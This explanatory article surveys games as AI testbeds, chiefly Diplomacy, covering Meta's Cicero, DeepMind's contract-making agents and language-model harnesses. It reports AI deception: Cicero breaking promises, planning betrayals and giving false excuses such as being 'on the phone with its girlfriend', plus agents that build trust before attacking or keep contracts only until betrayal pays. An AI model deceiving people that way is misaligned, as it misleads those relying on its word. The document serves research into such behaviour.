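# Games as a testbed and public showcase for the strategic behaviour of AI agents

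## What a game testbed is and how Diplomacy is played

A game testbed is a game that researchers use to run experiments on AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Today the agent is usually a large language model. Software called a harness describes the state of the game to the model, collects its moves and messages, and keeps its notes. Researchers write the instructions, run many matches and study what the players did. Some mainly want to know how well a model plays, and others how it treats the other players, such as whether it keeps agreements, whom it attacks and when it lies. The games range from chess and poker to Werewolf, a party game in which a secret minority tries to go undetected, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals that Allan B. Calhamer created in 1954.

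The more common kind of test is a question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed list of problems with known answers. Once the strong models all score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish them (saturation), and once the questions have leaked into training data, a high score may only reflect memory (contamination). *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives both problems as reasons for building a public platform, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, where models play each other. The test gets harder as models improve because the opponents improve too.

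Games differ from most current benchmarks by including a second party with aims of its own. Many current benchmarks do test more than factual knowledge, since they have an agent repair software or operate a computer over many steps. The media company Every, which has a stake in a business that trains AI through games, overstates the contrast when it complains in *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* that benchmarks "only check facts".

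Games can saturate too. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so match results can't distinguish two flawless players. Other games barely separate today's models. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran ten models against one another in five small games from economics. Every model averaged between 48.5 and 50.6 points out of 100 in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields.

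Games don't eliminate contamination either. *OmniGameArena* (2026) uses newly built games because a model shown screenshots of games from existing benchmarks readily recognised them and could describe their mechanics from memory. Knowing the rules of a game is still a much smaller advantage than knowing the answers to an exam, since opponents play differently each time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness that lets ordinary language models play the game, calls Diplomacy impossible to solve by memorisation. That seems right for whole matches but is probably too strong for the opening turns, which hobbyists have been writing strategy guides about for decades.

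### Why a game makes a usable experiment

A game's rules are known in full and a program can enforce them, so nobody has to argue about whether a move was legal or who won. Some other tests ask people or language models to pick the better of two answers, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that such judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering replies. Games avoid this problem only when determining the result. Deciding whether a chat message amounted to a promise still takes a reader.

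A game also leaves a complete record, which researchers can use to study questions the game wasn't designed to answer. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had seven models at a time play a contest based on the television show *Survivor*. The players talk in private and vote each other out, and at the end the eliminated players choose the winner. The logs of 999 games include the private conversations, the public speeches, and the votes with the reasons the models gave for them. Murphy found that models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist made by their own company than models from other companies were.

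Researchers also set the incentives. In Game Arena, they instruct each poker model to maximise its expected winnings, because it might otherwise reasonably play timidly to protect its chips, or play to entertain. In Werewolf, they instruct each model to put its team's victory above its own survival. These instructions make the results interpretable but limit what they show. A model given the werewolf role has in effect been ordered to deceive, so its lies are good evidence that it can deceive but weak evidence that it would do so unprompted.

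Finally, researchers can run the game again. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the game definitions, model versions, prompts and scoring rules for each release of its results. Where possible, it also fixes the random seeds, the numbers that determine a shuffle or a starting position. Two models can then play the same position with the seats swapped. In Game Arena's poker matches, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats in between, so that good cards favour neither model overall. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues had every model under test play France in twenty games against the same six opponents. They can also freeze a match at an important moment and replay that phase between 30 and 120 times under changed conditions, which takes roughly an eightieth of the text processing that whole matches would.

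Researchers can repeat a game under the same conditions, but they will rarely get the same match, because language models choose their words partly at random and each player's variation affects the next player's choice. Mammadli and colleagues found that it took about 150 repeats for comparisons between models to become stable, whereas earlier work on question-and-answer tests had found that about five help a great deal. The figure of 150 comes from games one round long, so it does not apply directly to Diplomacy, where a single match contains hundreds of decisions. Still, twenty matches per model is not many, and the margins of error in the Diplomacy rankings overlap.

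### A few terms from game theory

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is always another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a price but would both lose if the deal fell through. Most popular test games are zero-sum. Of the eight two-player games in the suite that Plomecka and colleagues run, all but bargaining are zero-sum.

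A game has hidden information when some players know things that others do not, like the cards in a poker hand. In chess, both players see everything. According to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf, which have hidden information, to a platform that had started with chess, because people seldom have all the facts when they make decisions outside games.

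Cheap talk means messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. "I won't attack you this spring" is cheap talk if the rules don't penalize the speaker for attacking anyway. Cheap talk can still carry information, but only when the listener has some reason to believe it.

The last two terms describe the models. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they both get the worst result. Mammadli and colleagues found that one mid-sized model in IBM's Granite family dared in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family never dared. Presumably all three could pick either move, so they differed in propensity. The daring model's moves show that it was reckless, but someone who saw only its score, 69.6 points against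 roughly 87 for the other two, could mistake it for a less able player.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls one power in Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under the official rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the players draw their powers at random, and this draw is the only luck in the game.

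The map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre a power controls supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and each other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. The first power to control 18 centres, one more than half, wins. The surviving powers can also agree to end the game early and share a draw equally.

A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. They go off in twos and threes, trade plans, spread rumours and make threats. Then each player secretly writes one order for every unit, and they all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit's hold or move. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. After each Fall turn, the players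 count their centres and add or remove units to match. Researchers call the game with negotiation full-press Diplomacy and the version without any communication no-press.

Two further rules produce most of the difficulty. Only one unit can stand in a province, and all units are equally strong.

### One attack, with and without help

Suppose a German army holds Burgundy, a province between France and Germany, and France orders its army in Marseilles to move there. Each army has a strength of 1. An attacker needs more strength than the defender, so the attack fails and both armies stay where they are.

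A second army in Gascony, which also borders Burgundy, can support the army from Marseilles instead of moving. The attack then has strength 2 against the defence's 1, so the French army takes Burgundy. The German army must retreat or leave the board.

In the rulebook's version of this example, both attacking armies are French, so France controls both orders. If the army in Gascony is English instead, France needs England's support. A unit may support another player's unit, so England can promise to help, but France must write its own order before seeing England's. If England's army holds, France attacks with a strength of 1 and fails. The attack also fails if England supports a move to some other province, because support only counts when it matches the move exactly.

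| What the other players order | Attack | Defence | Result for France |
|---|---|---|---|
| England promised nothing and gives no support | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| England supports the move, as promised | 2 | 1 | Takes Burgundy |
| England promised support but holds | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| England supports the move; a German army in Munich supports Burgundy | 2 | 2 | Fails |
| England supports the move; an Italian army in Spain attacks Gascony | 1 | 1 | Fails |

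In the last row, England kept its word, but France's attack on Burgundy still failed because England's supporting unit was attacked. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, even if the attack itself fails, unless it comes from the province the support is directed against (here Burgundy). The map looks the same as it does after the broken promise two rows higher, so anyone counting broken promises has to read the orders as well as the positions.

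Lying takes little effort and can set the other players back. In another of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. Russia's army holds instead, so neither German unit can move and both lose a turn.

### Why the game tests negotiation

A whole game of Diplomacy is zero-sum. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw among *n* survivors as 1/*n* for each, the seven players' scores always add up to 1. Individual turns are mixed-motive. For example, England and France can both gain from Germany's collapse, but each can gain a little more by betraying the other at the right moment.

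The support rules mean that no power gets far alone. A power can support its own attacks, but with only three or four units it has few left for defence, and its neighbours can combine against it. *Introduction to Diplomacy*, an essay for players, describes the essence of good play as making sure that when two powers gang up on a third, you are one of the two.

No promise in Diplomacy is enforceable. Players may sign documents, but the rules set no penalty for breaking them, so only the other players can punish a liar, later in the game. The *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023), from the game's current publisher, Renegade Game Studios, warns newcomers that since no player starts out able to eliminate another, someone who lies constantly will run out of allies. Meta AI, which has built a program that plays the game, goes further and presents building trust and cooperating as the only way to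 win. The older rulebook seems closer to the truth in warning that a player needs help to survive but must eventually stand alone to win.

Each turn, a player must therefore judge which offers to trust. England's offer of support is believable if England also wants the Germans out of Burgundy, but less so if an English fleet is sitting off the French coast. A strong tactician can win despite clumsy diplomacy, so a victory alone is poor evidence of negotiating skill. Comparing full-press with no-press matches is one way to separate negotiating skill from tactical skill.

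### From chess programs to language models

Games have served as public tests of AI for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus outplayed professionals soon afterwards. All of these games are zero-sum, and none of the programs had to persuade anyone through conversation. *Human Modeling and Strategic Reasoning in the Game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Miller and Farina, 2022), a demonstration of research at Meta, argued that useful agents would have to cooperate with people as well as compete against them. That year, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Meta's Cicero had reached human-level play. Early in 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publicly backed testing language models against each other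 in games instead of on fixed tests, and Noam Brown, who had worked on both Pluribus and Cicero, suggested that the leading models play Diplomacy together. Karpathy's work inspired AI Diplomacy, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*, and in June 2025 Every began streaming matches with a language model in each of the seven seats. According to the project's page, Every's *AI Diplomacy*, its builder wanted to learn which models were trustworthy, a question about propensity, and which would win under pressure, a question about capability. Unlike Deep Blue or Cicero, these were general-purpose models that nobody had trained specially for the game.

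## Cicero and other agents built for Diplomacy

Researchers have been writing programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s. The early programs followed hand-written rules and negotiated in fixed formulas, such as an offer of peace. In 2019 one team trained a neural network to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games. The network beat the hand-written programs by a wide margin, but it could play only the no-press game, in which players cannot send messages. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first program to negotiate in ordinary English and compete successfully against people.

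Researchers studying the general-purpose models that play Diplomacy today still ask two questions that arose with Cicero: how much of a program's success comes from its negotiating, and whether a program that breaks a promise has lied.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero consisted of a planner, which chose moves, and a language model, which wrote messages. The language model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It learned first from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages people had exchanged in 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. The planner gave the language model an "intent", which listed the orders Cicero planned to give and the orders it would propose to the recipient of the message.

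Each turn began with a prediction. An imitation model, which had learned from human games, read the board and Cicero's conversations and estimated how likely each player was to choose each set of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues found imitation alone unreliable, since such a model can pick up accidental links between what players say and what they do. They therefore assumed that every player also tries to do well. Their planning method, piKL, looks for the strategy π that maximises

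*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ · *D*(π, τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected score, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π strays from that prediction. λ sets the size of the penalty for straying. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to τ · exp(*u*/λ). The planner repeats this calculation for the players involved, each time against the average of the strategies found so far, until the predictions settle.

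Suppose England has promised France its support. People who write that message in the same position keep their word 80% of the time, but England can expect 20% of the final points if it keeps the promise and 30% if it attacks.

| λ | England keeps its promise | England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 97% |

With a high λ the prediction follows human habit, and with a low λ it follows England's interest. This was Cicero's only protection against liars, as it had no separate component for spotting them. (*Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used one of Cicero's own models to flag proposals that were probably deceptive.)

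Cicero then chose the orders that would score best against these predictions. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast. When England accepted on condition that Cicero move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

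The chosen orders became Cicero's half of the intent. For the other half, Cicero considered only orders that the recipient was reasonably likely to give, and picked the ones that helped Cicero most. The language model then wrote a message to fit this intent. An intent in which Cicero moves into Bulgaria with the recipient's help might produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Experts rated messages from 126 positions and judged that 93% matched Cicero's planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the intent nor the board.

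Finally, several filters checked each message. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocked any that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the deadline it played the latest version.

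### Why the planner had to stay close to human play

A program can learn chess through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself and keeping whatever wins. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can in principle reach a strategy that no opponent beats on average, whether or not the opponent plays like a human.

Copies of one program that train together can settle on conventions that work among themselves but fail with human partners who never adopted them. In earlier experiments, negotiating programs that learned through self-play completed their tasks in a language that people couldn't interpret. The problem also arises without language. A self-play program that Bakhtin and colleagues had built earlier was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did poorly in games with several people because it did not behave as potential allies expected.

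Meta's team therefore applied the penalty for straying from human play during self-play as well. Simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation, so the copies trained without talking. The team relied on the fact that human players' recorded moves already reflect what those players had said to one another.

A program trained with this penalty can still surprise experts. In the same year Meta built Diplodocus, a no-press program that was also trained to stay close to human play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. He recalled that when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets, which left its border with France weak. Experienced players avoid this, but it worked for Diplodocus. Most French players saw a naval Germany as no threat and left it alone, so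 the strategy was good only against opponents who reacted as people do.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, against 82 different people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Bakhtin and colleagues scored each player in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres held. For example, if five survivors hold 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader has 35% of the centres but receives 52% of the points.

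Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among the seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

"Human-level" is a fair description of these results, at least for fast games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time limit helped hide Cicero's mistakes, because people in a hurry make similar ones, and they expect slower formats to be harder.

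The opponents did not know that a program was playing in their game. The team did not disclose this until the research was over, partly because some people in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it. Cicero therefore earned its scores against people who took it for a person, and the scores don't show whether it won through its messages or its moves.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

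Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time. He added that it sometimes changed its plans.

The reasons for this design were largely practical. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, explained that they gave up on deception because Cicero was bad at estimating how much a lie would hurt it later (*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, said that Cicero played better when it didn't lie (Vice, *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*).

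In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published games and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In the most serious case, Cicero first agreed with Germany on an attack through the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this case, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

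That argument is too strong, given how Cicero worked. *We need to talk about Cicero* goes through the exchange message by message. Because Cicero made a new plan after every message, it could have planned to help Germany, switched to protecting England just before writing to England, and switched back before writing to Germany again. Each message would then have been true when it was sent. The same essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since England ends up misled in either case. A record of Cicero's intent at each message could settle which account is right, but the messages alone can't.

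Several features of the design made broken promises likely even if every message was sincere in Lewis's sense. One was that Cicero's own messages had little influence on its choice of moves. Cicero added to each option's expected score a bonus of 0.003 times the logarithm of how likely a human would be to play it after the same conversation. If a promise made the promised move a hundred times more likely than the betrayal, the promised move's bonus would be only about 0.014 larger than the betrayal's. If the planner measures scores as shares of the final points, Cicero would still choose a betrayal worth two percentage points more.

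Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its planning, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn. Cicero used a model that imitated human players to fill in the later part of an intent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game.

Cicero also had no rule requiring it to tell a player when its plan changed, and its filter for harmful messages tended to block such warnings. According to Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues, when Cicero was about to betray someone, the language model produced honest candidate messages, the filter rejected them all, and Cicero sent the victim nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and said it hadn't seen the message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from people who had also gone quiet. Players often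 forgave the betrayal and kept cooperating.

The excuse was false, and no change of plan can explain it. An intent lists orders on the board, so a filter that compares messages with intents cannot check whether Cicero had read its mail. The same gap explains Park and colleagues' most quoted example, in which a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

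Meta's description holds for most of what Cicero said about its current moves, but Park and colleagues are right that people could not rely on its promises. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a sincere promise can count if the speaker regularly drops such promises without notice. If a lie requires a false belief or a promise that the speaker never meant to keep, Cicero clearly broke its promise about the demilitarised zone, but it is unclear whether it lied.

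Even if an agent's messages are perfectly honest, its moves can still mislead other players. Diplodocus, which could not send messages, played Italy in one game against Zijlstra's Austria. It repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. He came to trust it enough to leave himself slightly open, and it immediately attacked.

### How much the negotiating mattered

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often or whether it gained much by doing so. To measure this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players exchanged 27,665 messages. This time people knew they were facing a program, and they marked the messages they thought were lies.

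Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The comparison by country is better evidence of Cicero's skill. Cicero finished with more centres on average than the people who played the same country, by 7.9 to 1.0 as Austria but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation and logged Cicero's intents for comparison. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if a player then made the suggested move and had not originally planned it. They counted a commitment as broken if the player's final orders did not include the promised move.

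| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero also broke fewer commitments than people, which is hard to reconcile with the label "expert liar". The figures for broken commitments are rough, though. When the researchers checked their software, only 51% of the commitments it had flagged as broken really were, and it had missed 29% of the real cases.

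People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five in the messages between humans. They also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to humans, and give both as shares of all the messages people sent. The lies make up about 5% of the messages people sent to Cicero and 2% of those they sent to humans.

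This distrust complicates the finding on persuasion. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were Cicero, so they may have ignored its suggestions because Cicero made them rather than because they were unconvincing. Cicero may have persuaded people more often in Meta's league, where nobody knew which player it was.

A second experiment tested the value of talk. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best of these settings yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. Cicero therefore gained almost nothing from sending meaningful messages when it played copies of itself. The experiment doesn't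 show that messages are equally useless with people, who might refuse to cooperate with a player who writes nonsense.

The two experiments together are good evidence that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Jonathan May, a co-author, goes further. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes him calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. The low rate of broken commitments suggests that this is an exaggeration, at least for messages about specific moves.

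### What makes a promise worth keeping

Cicero's designers tried to build honesty into its messages. At DeepMind, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) instead studied when a program that could break agreements would keep them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, they let programs that played no-press Diplomacy agree on contracts for the next turn. A contract formally restricted each side's orders, so a program could check exactly whether the other side had kept it. In one version, two players could only agree not to attack each other, while in the other they could agree on every order that both would give.

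The programs looked for good contracts by simulating the next turn under many possible deals. They favoured deals with a high product of the two sides' gains, measured against having no deal, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a deal that raises each side's chance of winning by three percentage points (product 9) beats one that raises one side's chance by five points and the other's by one (product 5).

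At first the contracts were binding. Programs that could make the detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate, and the simple peace agreements gave an advantage of up to 56%. The rules on support explain the gain. If England's army is bound to support the French attack on Burgundy, France can order the attack without fearing that England will hold instead.

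Then the researchers allowed some programs to break contracts. The more sophisticated of these programs calculated its best orders on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement. It won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their contracts. Part of its advantage came from having advance information about its partner's orders.

The researchers tried two defences. Some programs refused all further agreements with a player who had broken one, which cut the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised the difference between their own chance of winning and the deviator's. When the punishers outnumbered the deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishers.

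However, a deviator can adapt by waiting. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to play against six punishers. It kept every contract until breaking one brought a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate. In the peace version, it broke contracts at turn 82 of 101 on average, in the games where it broke any. It honoured 99.8% of its contracts in that version and still won 1.7% more often than the punishers.

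This result shows, as Kramár and colleagues argue, that punishment encourages truthful communication. It also shows that ranking players by how often they keep their promises can mislead. The tuned deviator would look almost perfectly trustworthy on that measure, although it was ready to break any contract as soon as it would benefit. Detecting this would require examining the few moments when betrayal was both advantageous and safe.

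The punishers are also in a weaker position than the headline result suggests. Punishing puts them at some disadvantage, particularly when many players cheat, so programs that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. Kramár and colleagues expect that playing many games against the same opponents would strengthen the incentive to cooperate, since a betrayal on the last turn of one game could then have consequences in the next.

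## How a general language model is set up to play

A general-purpose language model has no component that calculates Diplomacy moves, as Cicero and DeepMind's contract-making programs did. It takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between requests unless the new request includes the earlier material. The harness has to compensate for these limitations. With the harness that Duffy and colleagues released in August 2025, even models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, can finish a game for about a dollar.

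In Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), Duffy recalls that the team's first version converted every territory, unit and possible move into tables that grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models made random moves, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from those tables. A person obviously could not, so the team rewrote everything as plain text.

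### One turn, from the board to the orders

An open-source Diplomacy engine stores the position and enforces the rules. Each turn, the harness converts the position into text. For each unit, it works out the shortest routes to nearby foreign units and supply centres, taking into account that armies can't cross water. This is a paraphrase of Duffy and colleagues' sample entry for the Russian fleet in Sevastopol at the start of the game:

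> **Sevastopol** (coast, supply centre). You (Russia) control it and have a fleet here.
> **Neighbours:** Armenia, Black Sea, Rumania.
> **Nearest foreign units:** Turkish fleet in Ankara, via Armenia; Turkish army in Constantinople, via the Black Sea.
> **Nearest supply centres you don't control:** Ankara (Turkey), Bulgaria (nobody), Constantinople (Turkey).
> **Possible orders:** Move to Armenia (the Turkish units in Ankara and Smyrna could support this). Move to Rumania (the Austrian army in Budapest could support this). Move to the Black Sea (the Turkish fleet in Ankara could support this). Hold (your army in Moscow could support this).

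The sample leaves out the most obvious target, Rumania itself, which is an unowned supply centre one move away. Another sample, for Venice, wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre. If the harness produced these entries unedited, some bad moves may come from errors in the description rather than from the model.

The model also receives a list of all units and centres, the orders from earlier turns, its own goals, its ratings of the other players on a five-point scale from enemy to ally, and recent entries from its private diary. The text includes the year the game will end, 1925 in the benchmark matches. This may affect how the models behave, because a player who knows which turn is the last risks little by breaking a promise on that turn.

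The seven models then negotiate in three rounds. In each round, they all write at the same time, either privately to particular players or to everyone. A reply can only arrive in the following round, so an offer, an answer and a confirmation use up all three of the turn's rounds. That is enough for two players to agree on an attack, but hardly enough for a deal that needs a third player's consent.

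After the talks, each model writes a private summary of what it agreed to, which orders it plans to give, and whether it intends to keep its agreements. It also updates its goals and ratings. This summary is close to the record of intent that would have helped settle the dispute over Cicero, although a model's stated plan may not be what determines its orders. The model is warned that it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it must put anything important in the summary. If it leaves out a promise, it may break that promise without deciding to.

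Finally, the model reasons about its move and writes its orders in a fixed notation, such as "A PAR - PIC" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy. The harness supplies a list of legal orders but leaves out support for another power's units, which the model has to work out from the map. As the Sevastopol entry shows, a model can read off which foreign units could help it, but not which ones it could help. This probably makes a promise of support harder to carry out than a promise to stay away, which matters when researchers count broken promises.

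If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an unusable answer, the harness tries again. If the retry also fails, the unit holds or, during negotiation, the model sends no message. On the board, such a hold looks the same as a deliberate one. For example, if England miswrites its order to support France's attack on Burgundy, the attack fails just as it would if England had meant to betray France.

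With the plain prompt, the engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model. At a rate of 10%, if errors were independent, a power with eight units would give at least one invalid order in 57% of its turns. Most models gave more invalid orders per turn as their armies grew, but the number barely rose for OpenAI's o3.

### How much the prompt changes play

The models also held too often. Holding can be the right way to defend a province, but a power can't reach 18 centres without moving. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times and measured how often Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, ordered its units to hold.

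| Prompt | Main change | Orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Take risks, because holds waste turns and even failed attacks tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Holding never wins; name the centres you will capture; more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Version 3 of the prompt also improved results. Devstral-Small, another Mistral model of the same size, won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with version 3. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but if the prompts were equally good, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about one time in fifty.

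Boldness may not account for all of the improvement. The models made more moves, but a larger share of their move orders also succeeded, as did a larger share of Mistral-Small's support orders. The models were therefore attacking more competently as well as more often. Because each version changed several things at once, these experiments can't separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the extra examples.

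Duffy and colleagues tested some changes separately by replaying a single turn many times with Devstral-Small in every seat. Three changes helped. The first repeated the legal moves in a short list, even though the longer description already contained them. The second explained support orders and gave twelve examples, but this mostly improved ordinary moves and did little for support orders. The third removed the record of earlier orders, which had tended to influence the model's new ones.

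The choice of prompt can change which model performs best. The company Every reported that an aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the basic prompt, but o3 led once the optimised prompts were included. A Diplomacy arena run by the company Softmax shows the effect of prompts more directly, because Claude plays for every entrant and each entrant supplies only a prompt. In one snapshot, the ratings of five entries ranged from 877 to 1158. Some of that spread may be due to luck, but none of it is due to differences between models.

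The prompts also make it harder to judge how aggressive a model is, because a model that attacks its neighbour is partly following instructions. Duffy and colleagues used the baseline prompt to compare models because they wanted minimal instruction that wouldn't bias behaviour. Yet its gameplay tips include "Expand aggressively" and advice to avoid passive holds. The instructions for choosing orders set 18 supply centres as the objective and add, "Nothing else will do," so a shared draw, the game's one peaceful ending, doesn't count as success.

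Differences between models under the same prompt are still informative. For instance, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, began its games with much more aggressive messages than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Kimi-K2 could simply be more ready to follow an instruction to be aggressive, rather than more aggressive without one. Running the same matches with a prompt that treats a shared draw as a good result would help to distinguish these two explanations.

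### A score belongs to the model and the harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, divides a harness into three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*), and the division also fits games. *C* selects what the model sees, *U* carries out its responses and updates the situation, and *T* determines when the run ends. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, *C* produces the board description and supplies the diary, *U* handles orders, retries and default holds, and *T* ends the match when someone wins or 1925 is over. A score measures the model and harness together, so changing any of the three procedures can change the score.

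The harness's effect on performance varies widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks on a software repair test in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to show a smaller effect. Across three models and three coding harnesses, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model.

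The 0.3% figure makes the harness's effect sound smaller than it is, because success on a single task depends mostly on the task. If half of all attempts succeed and two equally common harnesses differ by six percentage points in success rate, the choice of harness explains only about 0.4% of the variance. One of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two, but the choice of model clearly mattered more in that comparison. The harness mainly affected Kimi K3's costs, since the model used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

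The setup may matter more for small models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness, and Duffy and colleagues found smaller models particularly responsive to better prompts. But the setup can affect strong models too, as a dispute over a set of puzzle games showed in 2026.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, wanted to measure how well agents learn something new.

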